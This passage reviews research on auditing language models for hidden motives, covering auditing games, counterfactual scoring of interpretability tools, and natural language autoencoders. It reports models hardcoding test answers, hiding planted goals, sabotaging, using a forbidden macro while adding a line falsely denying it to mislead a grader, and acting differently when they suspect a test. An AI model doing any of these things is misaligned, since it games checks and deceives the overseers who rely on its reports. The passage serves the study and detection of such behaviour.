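The third problem is that recognising evidence for a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the hypothesis. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected answers to known tests. The autoencoder surfaced a directly relevant feature, "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating.

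In that case, the dictionary had a relevant feature, the feature was active and the tool displayed it. The audit failed at the last step, which was to name the motive from what the tool displayed. Better reconstruction would not have prevented that failure, but a better auditor might have. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help to use tools well, so some of the weakness they measured in internal tools may be due to the agent.

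### Scoring tools by counterfactual predictions

An auditing game requires a planted motive, but *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a test that uses behaviour nobody planted. The test scores an interpretability tool by how much it helps someone predict the effect of changing a prompt.

In one example, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum. Gemma claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. The names of the function's two inputs evidently caused these mistakes, because when the researchers changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", and changed nothing else, Gemma made this kind of mistake in only 1 of 30 answers.

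Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of investigation with a system called CHIVE. It samples a model's answers to thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and flags unexpected behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs after each edit. From these experiments, the researchers write up to two true and two false claims per investigation, each saying that a particular edit substantially changes the behaviour. A claim is true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved the rate by 15 or less. The false claims are plausible because the agent selected each edit as worth testing.

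To score a tool, the researchers show a second agent the original conversation and one claim, and ask for the probability that the claim is true. Some agents see only the conversation, and others can also consult the tool up to five times. The agents can't edit the prompt or alter the activations, since they would then be running the experiment rather than predicting it. If $q_{true}$ and $q_{false}$ are the probabilities an agent gives to a randomly chosen true claim and a randomly chosen false one, its score is

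$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(q_{true} > q_{false})$$

with ties counted as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The tool's value is its uplift:

$$\text{uplift} = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{with tool}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{conversation only}}$$

The table gives the AUROC of three predicting models on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Available to the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
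|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |
| Plus natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. For Gemma, varying the number of tool calls or the amount of text per call gave uplifts between −0.012 and +0.004, none distinguishable from zero. Several of the researchers had helped develop activation oracles or natural language autoencoders, so they had little reason to want this result.

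The tools changed the predictors' answers, but for the worse about as often as for the better. In one conversation, Gemma had to look up the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch. The user hadn't named a channel, so Gemma filled in "xqc", copied from a default setting for an unrelated tool. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and the predictor that saw them wrongly concluded that Gemma had picked a famous name and that changing the default wouldn't matter. The predictor that saw only the conversation correctly predicted that changing it would matter.

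Karvonen and colleagues think the tools failed because they describe what is present in an activation but not what causes what. They examined 479 claims about edits that did change Gemma's behaviour. The natural language autoencoder's text explicitly stated the causal link for only three. More often it mentioned the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour separately, and a reader could already see both in the conversation.

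This is evidence against relying on activation readings to explain behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about motives. Every claim concerns a cause in the prompt, whereas a motive would affect the model's behaviour across many prompts. The rules also exclude all interventions, including ablation, and the researchers tested no circuit-tracing method. The researchers suggest that causal links might be readable only from the weights or circuits. If so, an attribution graph might produce uplift where a list of active features doesn't.

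They also question the usual defence that interpretability tools are for suggesting hypotheses, not testing them. When a model has done something strange, they expect that a leading language model can nearly always guess roughly the right cause within 10–100 tries, so the difficult part is choosing among the guesses. AuditBench's agent had trouble thinking of the right hypothesis at all, which seems to conflict with this, but it had to discover the strange behaviour as well as explain it. A developer looking for an unknown motive also has to do both.

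### Planted and natural motives

Tools that failed to predict Gemma's behaviour have helped auditors find planted objectives. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to the planting, because training on a narrow set of examples often leaves concepts active that are unrelated to the prompt. One test model had learned to keep a secret word, and an auditor could find the word by listing the concepts active at the start of the model's reply and flagging any unrelated to the conversation. Natural behaviours usually have a cause in the prompt, so no active concept looks out of place.

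This weakens some of the evidence for the Jacobian lens, which showed traces of a planted goal even on an arithmetic question. Those traces could mean that motives in general are active nearly everywhere, or only that planted motives are. Sheshadri and colleagues raise a similar concern about AuditBench, citing evidence that narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. A motive that emerged gradually from ordinary training might be more widely spread and harder to read.

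The way researchers plant a behaviour can matter nearly as much as the tool they use to look for it. With the same 14 behaviours, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% on document-trained models with milder concealment training and 22.2% on conversation-trained models with stricter concealment training. Individual tools' overall rates ranged from 22.3% to 58.0%. On the hardest targets, 9 of 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. An evaluation using only the easiest targets would have made internal tools look useful in general, and nobody knows which targets a natural motive would most resemble.

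Planted motives could also be harder to find than some natural ones, because researchers train the models to resist discovery. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's auditing methods on models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide the sabotage. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless models. Including harmless models strengthens the test, but five models are very few. Someone picking three of the five at random would have had a one in ten chance of the same result. Treutlein and colleagues conclude only that an audit would probably detect overt sabotage by current Claude models.

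Developers already cite auditing games as evidence about real models. In a critique of Anthropic's risk report for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Redwood Research objects that the report's auditing games are not clearly representative.

### Audit success as a measure of progress

Some researchers think the field should adopt audit success as its main measure of progress anyway. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, proposed that auditing researchers' job is to build tools that improve auditing agents' performance on a standard set of test models. He argued that researchers in other parts of machine learning know exactly what they're trying to improve and how to tell whether they have, while alignment researchers usually don't. By this standard, a dictionary with excellent reconstruction would not count as progress unless it helped auditors.

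The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied under Marks's post that "Numbers-Go-Up Science" is an oxymoron. He argued that great science comes from new models and new ways of dividing up the world, which can't be compared quantitatively with the old ones. His argument is a reason to keep trying to understand networks fully even when current tools win more games. If dangerous patterns exist in some form that features don't describe, a tool built on features could find every planted motive in a benchmark and still miss a natural one. The benchmark would then give researchers no reason to look for a better theory.

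Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, but thought this one could be good if researchers developed it properly. The disagreement is partly about how well planted motives represent natural ones. If planted motives are representative, a rising success rate means that developers are more likely to catch a dangerous model. Otherwise, it may only mean that they have become good at detecting narrow training. Ngo's objection applies at least as strongly to explained variance, which relies on the assumption that a good description of an activation is one that rebuilds it from a few dictionary entries.

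### Connecting the two kinds of score

None of these audits shows whether better reconstruction leads to better auditing. To measure this, researchers would have to give auditors many dictionaries with different reconstruction scores. Bricken and colleagues compared two dictionaries that differed in their training data, and the later experiments mostly compared a single dictionary or set of dictionaries with other kinds of tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tracked explained variance and performance on several other tests as they trained natural language autoencoders, but those tests were much simpler than a full audit.

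A suitable experiment could use the AuditBench models. Researchers would train perhaps 30 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3.3 70B, varying the dictionary size, number of active features and autoencoder type. They would record each autoencoder's loss recovered and its explained variance with and without the dominant direction. Half the autoencoders would train on text that includes documents about the planted behaviours and half on text that doesn't, with similar ranges of reconstruction scores in both halves. Otherwise, an autoencoder might do better in audits because of its training text, and researchers could wrongly attribute the result to good reconstruction.

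The same agent would then audit the same targets with each dictionary. The 14 document-trained models with milder concealment are a sensible place to start, because internal tools helped on those models, while almost nothing helped on the hardest ones. Sixteen attempts per target with each of 30 dictionaries would require $30 \times 14 \times 16 = 6{,}720$ audits. Each dictionary's average success rate would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. With 30 dictionaries, a correlation between reconstruction and success would have to exceed about 0.36 to be significant at the 5% level.

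Researchers could separate the effect of reconstruction from that of coverage by fitting

$$\log\frac{p_{dm}}{1-p_{dm}} = \alpha_m + \beta\,s_d + \gamma\,k_{dm}$$

Here $p_{dm}$ is the chance that the agent succeeds on model $m$ with dictionary $d$, and $\alpha_m$ accounts for some models being harder than others. The dictionary's reconstruction score is $s_d$, and $k_{dm}$ is 1 if the dictionary has a feature for the planted behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers can determine $k_{dm}$ because they know what they planted. If $\beta$ is clearly positive, better reconstruction helps even among dictionaries that have the relevant feature. If $\beta$ is near zero and $\gamma$ is large, the agent needs the right feature and gains little from better reconstruction otherwise.

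The experiment should also include partly random dictionaries like those of Korznikov and colleagues, and some models with no planted behaviour, to measure false alarms. After each failed audit, someone who knows the answer should check whether the tool had displayed relevant evidence. Otherwise, a weak agent could make a good dictionary look useless. The same design would work for circuits if the agent received attribution graphs from replacement models with different replacement and completeness scores.

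## Reconstruction through written explanations

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes each activation in English and then rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Researchers can save an NLA at many points during training and compare its reconstruction score with how much its explanations reveal. This is the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether better reconstruction helps reveal motives. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the method in May 2026 and tried it on a model with a planted motive. Other groups have since trained NLAs on open models.

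### Training the verbalizer and the reconstructor

An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes an explanation of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the explanation, and a learned linear step converts its own final activation into a guess at the original. If $h$ is the original activation, rescaled to length 1, and $z$ is the explanation, training tries to reduce the loss

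$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim AV(h)}\;\|h-AR(z)\|^2$$

where $AV$ is the verbalizer and $AR$ is the reconstructor. Explained variance follows from this error in the same way as for a sparse autoencoder.

The copies can't do this without further training, because a language model has never received one of its own middle-layer activations as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave them a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to guess what a language model would be thinking about at the cut. They then trained the verbalizer to turn activations into these guesses and the reconstructor to turn the guesses back into activations. The warm start typically gave an explained variance of 0.3–0.4.

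Reinforcement learning follows the warm start. In the NLAs for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one. Explanations that lead to a smaller error get a higher reward, and training makes the verbalizer more likely to write similar ones. The reconstructor trains on the same explanations at the same time. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer drifts from its warm-start style, because the loss itself doesn't require readable text. In some early runs without the warm start, explained variance rose while the explanations became gibberish.

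Explained variance grew roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps and ended at 0.6–0.8, so each further gain of the same size required more training steps. If going from 100 to 1,000 steps adds 0.1, the next 0.1 takes another 9,000 steps. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the rise from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

### What improved with the score

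Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks where they could predict what an activation would contain. As explained variance rose, explanations became more informative on all five tasks, although some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% in accuracy on a classification task for Claude Opus 4.6. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest explained variance of the three throughout training but did best on four of the five tasks. The target models differ too much for this to prove anything, but it shows that explained variance can't be used to compare the usefulness of NLAs across models. A language model that read the original text would also do well on these tasks, so they don't show that NLAs reveal anything hidden.

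Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, confirmed the gain in information on three open models. They used pairs of similar passages, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge read only an NLA explanation of one of the passages and had to say who lent the book. The right explanation's log-probability advantage over the wrong one rose from roughly 0.6–1.1 nats after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 nats within a few hundred updates. The explanations had therefore gained information about the specific passage, not only about its topic.

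But usefulness doesn't always keep rising with the score. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on the interpretability website Neuronpedia, Lin and Chanin (2026) asked researchers for NLA benchmarks that are hard to game. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests that resemble parts of an audit and tracked the results through training on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one test, Qwen judged when a passage was written, and was usually more accurate using the NLA's explanations than using the passage itself. Another test used models that had learned to keep a secret word. In a third, Qwen answered mathematical problems without written working, and the explanation was checked for a plausible technique.

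Every score improved sharply in the first 100 of 500 training iterations. After that, reconstruction and recovery of the secret words kept improving, but the explanations became worse at revealing the historical period and the mathematical technique. Scores did not improve further on a test of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that some information useful to an auditor contributes little to reconstruction, so the verbalizer gradually replaces it with information that contributes more.

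They also found a way to reconstruct activations well without explaining them. One of their NLAs took 12 neighbouring activations as input at once, and its explanations copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the original text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no explanation, reached an explained variance of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for this NLA. A reader learns nothing from an explanation that repeats the text, though copying had not yet made the NLA clearly less useful in their tests.

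### False claims about the text

NLA explanations contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation referred to a specific source that the passage never mentions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 study on the Alignment Forum, cites figures showing that 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of its claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training.

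This surprised them somewhat, because true claims seem to be more useful to the reconstructor. They deleted individual claims from explanations and measured how much the reconstruction error grew. Deleting a true claim increased the error more on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. But the results for single explanations were too noisy to show reliably whether a particular claim was true. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

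On open models, truthfulness seems to decline. In the Alignment Forum study, which retrained an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B, the share of claims a judge considered true fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% after reinforcement learning. Lek and colleagues combined unsupported claims and writing defects into one index, which rose along with explained variance in all three of their models (correlations of 0.78 to 0.96). In four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, over 75% of claims had no support in the source text. This figure probably exaggerates the problem, because a correct remark about the model's own reasoning would also count as unsupported if the text didn't imply it.

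### Why a false explanation can score well

Lek and colleagues derive a formula that makes the problem clear. If the activation and its reconstruction both have length 1, the smallest average error that any reconstructor can achieve for an explanation $z$ is

$$2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of all the activations that receive that explanation. The error is small when those activations point in nearly the same direction. What the explanation means in English does not enter the formula. A verbalizer that always wrote "Paris" for texts about Rome and "Rome" for texts about Paris could score as well as a truthful one, because the reconstructor would learn to swap them back.

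The Alignment Forum study came close to building such a verbalizer. For the warm start, the researchers asked Claude for statements that were related to the text but entirely false. The resulting NLA started with an explained variance of 0.33, against 0.61 for a normal one, but reinforcement learning raised it to 0.68, close to the normal NLA's 0.70. After this training, 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. One possible reason it scored so well is that Claude, even when told to write falsehoods, usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. Explanations normally end with a paragraph about the last token, and an NLA trained to write only that paragraph reached 0.67.

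Reinforcement learning removes some kinds of nonsense. When the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every warm-start explanation, the verbalizer stopped producing it within 100 iterations. Because the sentence was always the same, it couldn't help the reconstructor tell activations apart. A false statement can still help if it varies with the text.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much reconstruction depends on specific claims by changing each claim to a false alternative. In a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the change made a detectable difference for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. That is a lower bound, since a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Replacing the content words ruined the reconstruction, but paraphrasing did not. The score seems to reflect the gist of an explanation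 more than its details, which would explain why the deletion test was so noisy.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar pattern using a released reconstructor as the judge. The right explanation beat explanations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it beat a version of itself with one false claim added or substituted only 60.2% of the time, about one and a half standard errors above chance. The sample had just 35 cases, and the experiment treated the NLA's own explanation as true even though it may have contained errors.

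A pair of models could also develop a private code, in which false wording carries real information to the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes reduced explained variance only slightly, which is good evidence against codes based on exact wording. But a paraphrase of "Paris" still refers to Paris, so the swap with Rome would pass these tests. Dingeto used a stricter check on small artificial models, replacing the reconstructor with one that had never trained with the verbalizer. Private codes had appeared in all five standard runs, and the new reconstructor largely failed to use the false wording while still using the true claims.

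Researchers can try to reward truth directly. Bazzani and Mossing added a judge that penalised false claims. Explanations became vague when they used the judge throughout training, but more accurate when they used it only for the last 50 iterations. The judge could check claims against the text and its likely continuations, but it neither rewarded nor penalised claims about the model's inner state. Lek and colleagues instead had the reconstructor use the explanation to remove noise from an activation. This limited the growth in unsupported claims, although they acknowledge that it can still reward false wording.

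### Searching for the planted motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploits flaws in reward models. They trained the NLA on general text, at a layer just before the middle of the model. They first gave it activations from nine prompts, ranging from a question about hidden goals to a request for an omelette recipe, and counted terms related to the motive in its explanations. Some explanations named the invented Oxford study. The count generally rose during training, but it also spiked about halfway through, for reasons the researchers don't understand. They suggest that the count may be noisy or that an NLA's recall of a single concept may not improve steadily.

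The full audit used an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no knowledge of the original auditing game. The agent could talk to the target model and, depending on the condition, also use the NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. In a typical success, it got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply and found explanations describing this as a known reward-model bias.

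Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts. Agents with neither did so in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA also raised the success rate when agents could search all of the training data. It did not significantly increase the number of odd habits they found, so it helped mainly by connecting the habits to their cause.

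This is a real improvement, but an audit that succeeds so rarely still offers little reassurance when it finds nothing.

The choice of layer also mattered. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual habits but never the reward-model bias behind them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues knew to try an earlier layer because Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for the bias there. A developer looking for an unknown motive would not know which layer to try, and could learn nothing about the other layers from a high score at one. Bazzani and Mossing found a related problem: an NLA trained on layer 24 revealed six of their secret words more reliably from earlier activations. Giving the NLA 28 layers at once helped, even though it still had to reconstruct only one.

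It is also hard to tell how much of the successful explanations came from the activations. The verbalizer began as a copy of the target model, which had learned about the Oxford study in training, so the verbalizer could have supplied the connection from memory. If it did, the reconstruction score would not explain the success, though an auditor might not care where a correct answer came from.

### Signs that a model suspects a test

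A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used the NLA to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. In the blackmail test, the model did not attempt blackmail and never mentioned a test in its reasoning, but one explanation read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

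To measure this across many tests, they picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and ran the NLA on them. They counted a transcript as test-aware if a grader found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 explanations. The grader agreed with two researchers on 97% of 186 examples. Anthropic reports that the model showed test awareness by this measure in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations on its website.

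Nobody can check these figures against what the model believed. The researchers instead checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction when they changed the situation:

- It was generally higher on tests than in real use. It exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned being tested.
- It rose when they pushed the model's activations toward a representation of being tested, and fell when they pushed them the other way.
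- It fell or stayed the same when they rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more realistic, although several of the differences were within the noise.

They call the result a relative measure, suitable for comparing tests or conditions but not for estimating how strongly the model suspects a test. The rule about 50 tokens is arbitrary, and some arithmetic shows how much it matters. If each token independently has a 0.35% chance of producing a positive explanation, sampling 50 tokens flags about

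$$1-(1-0.0035)^{50} \approx 16\%$$

of transcripts. Sampling 10 tokens would flag 3%, and sampling 200 would flag 50%, with no change in the model. The measure can also miss awareness that the model states openly. On the blackmail test it gave a lower figure than simply reading the model's words, and even explanations of tokens right next to those words did not mention a test.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use, but deny that the experiments show that this state is a belief. A state that tracked artificial prompts or a benchmark's format would respond to the same changes in the same way. Their objection matters for motives because a model can detect an odd format without adjusting its behaviour for an examiner.

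### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release

Anthropic also used NLAs to investigate behaviours before it released Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case where the model replied in Russian, the explanations mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Across five transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations kept mentioning the language the model later used and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that somebody had translated prompts into English but left the replies untranslated, and they later found training data of this kind. Because the evidence for the cause came from the data, the conclusion doesn't depend on the explanations being accurate.

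In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own result, and an attribution graph supported this. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. An auditor who had read only the explanation at that token could easily have reported a motive that wasn't there.

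The NLA came closest to reading an ordinary model's motive in an audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model used a macro in a task that forbade macros, and added a line to its code saying it had used none. The NLA's explanations described the line as a way to mislead a grader, something the model never mentioned in its output.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this kind of reasoning in a simpler setting with Opus 4.6. They asked for an odd number while the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. They then edited the NLA's explanation to say that even numbers were penalised, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model gave odd numbers much more often. They consider this evidence that the NLA had captured a belief about the reward that influenced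 the choice. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to recur through Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may simply have acted like a new instruction. They think the experiment shows that the altered state affects the model's choice, but that the state could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a disposition toward certain answers.
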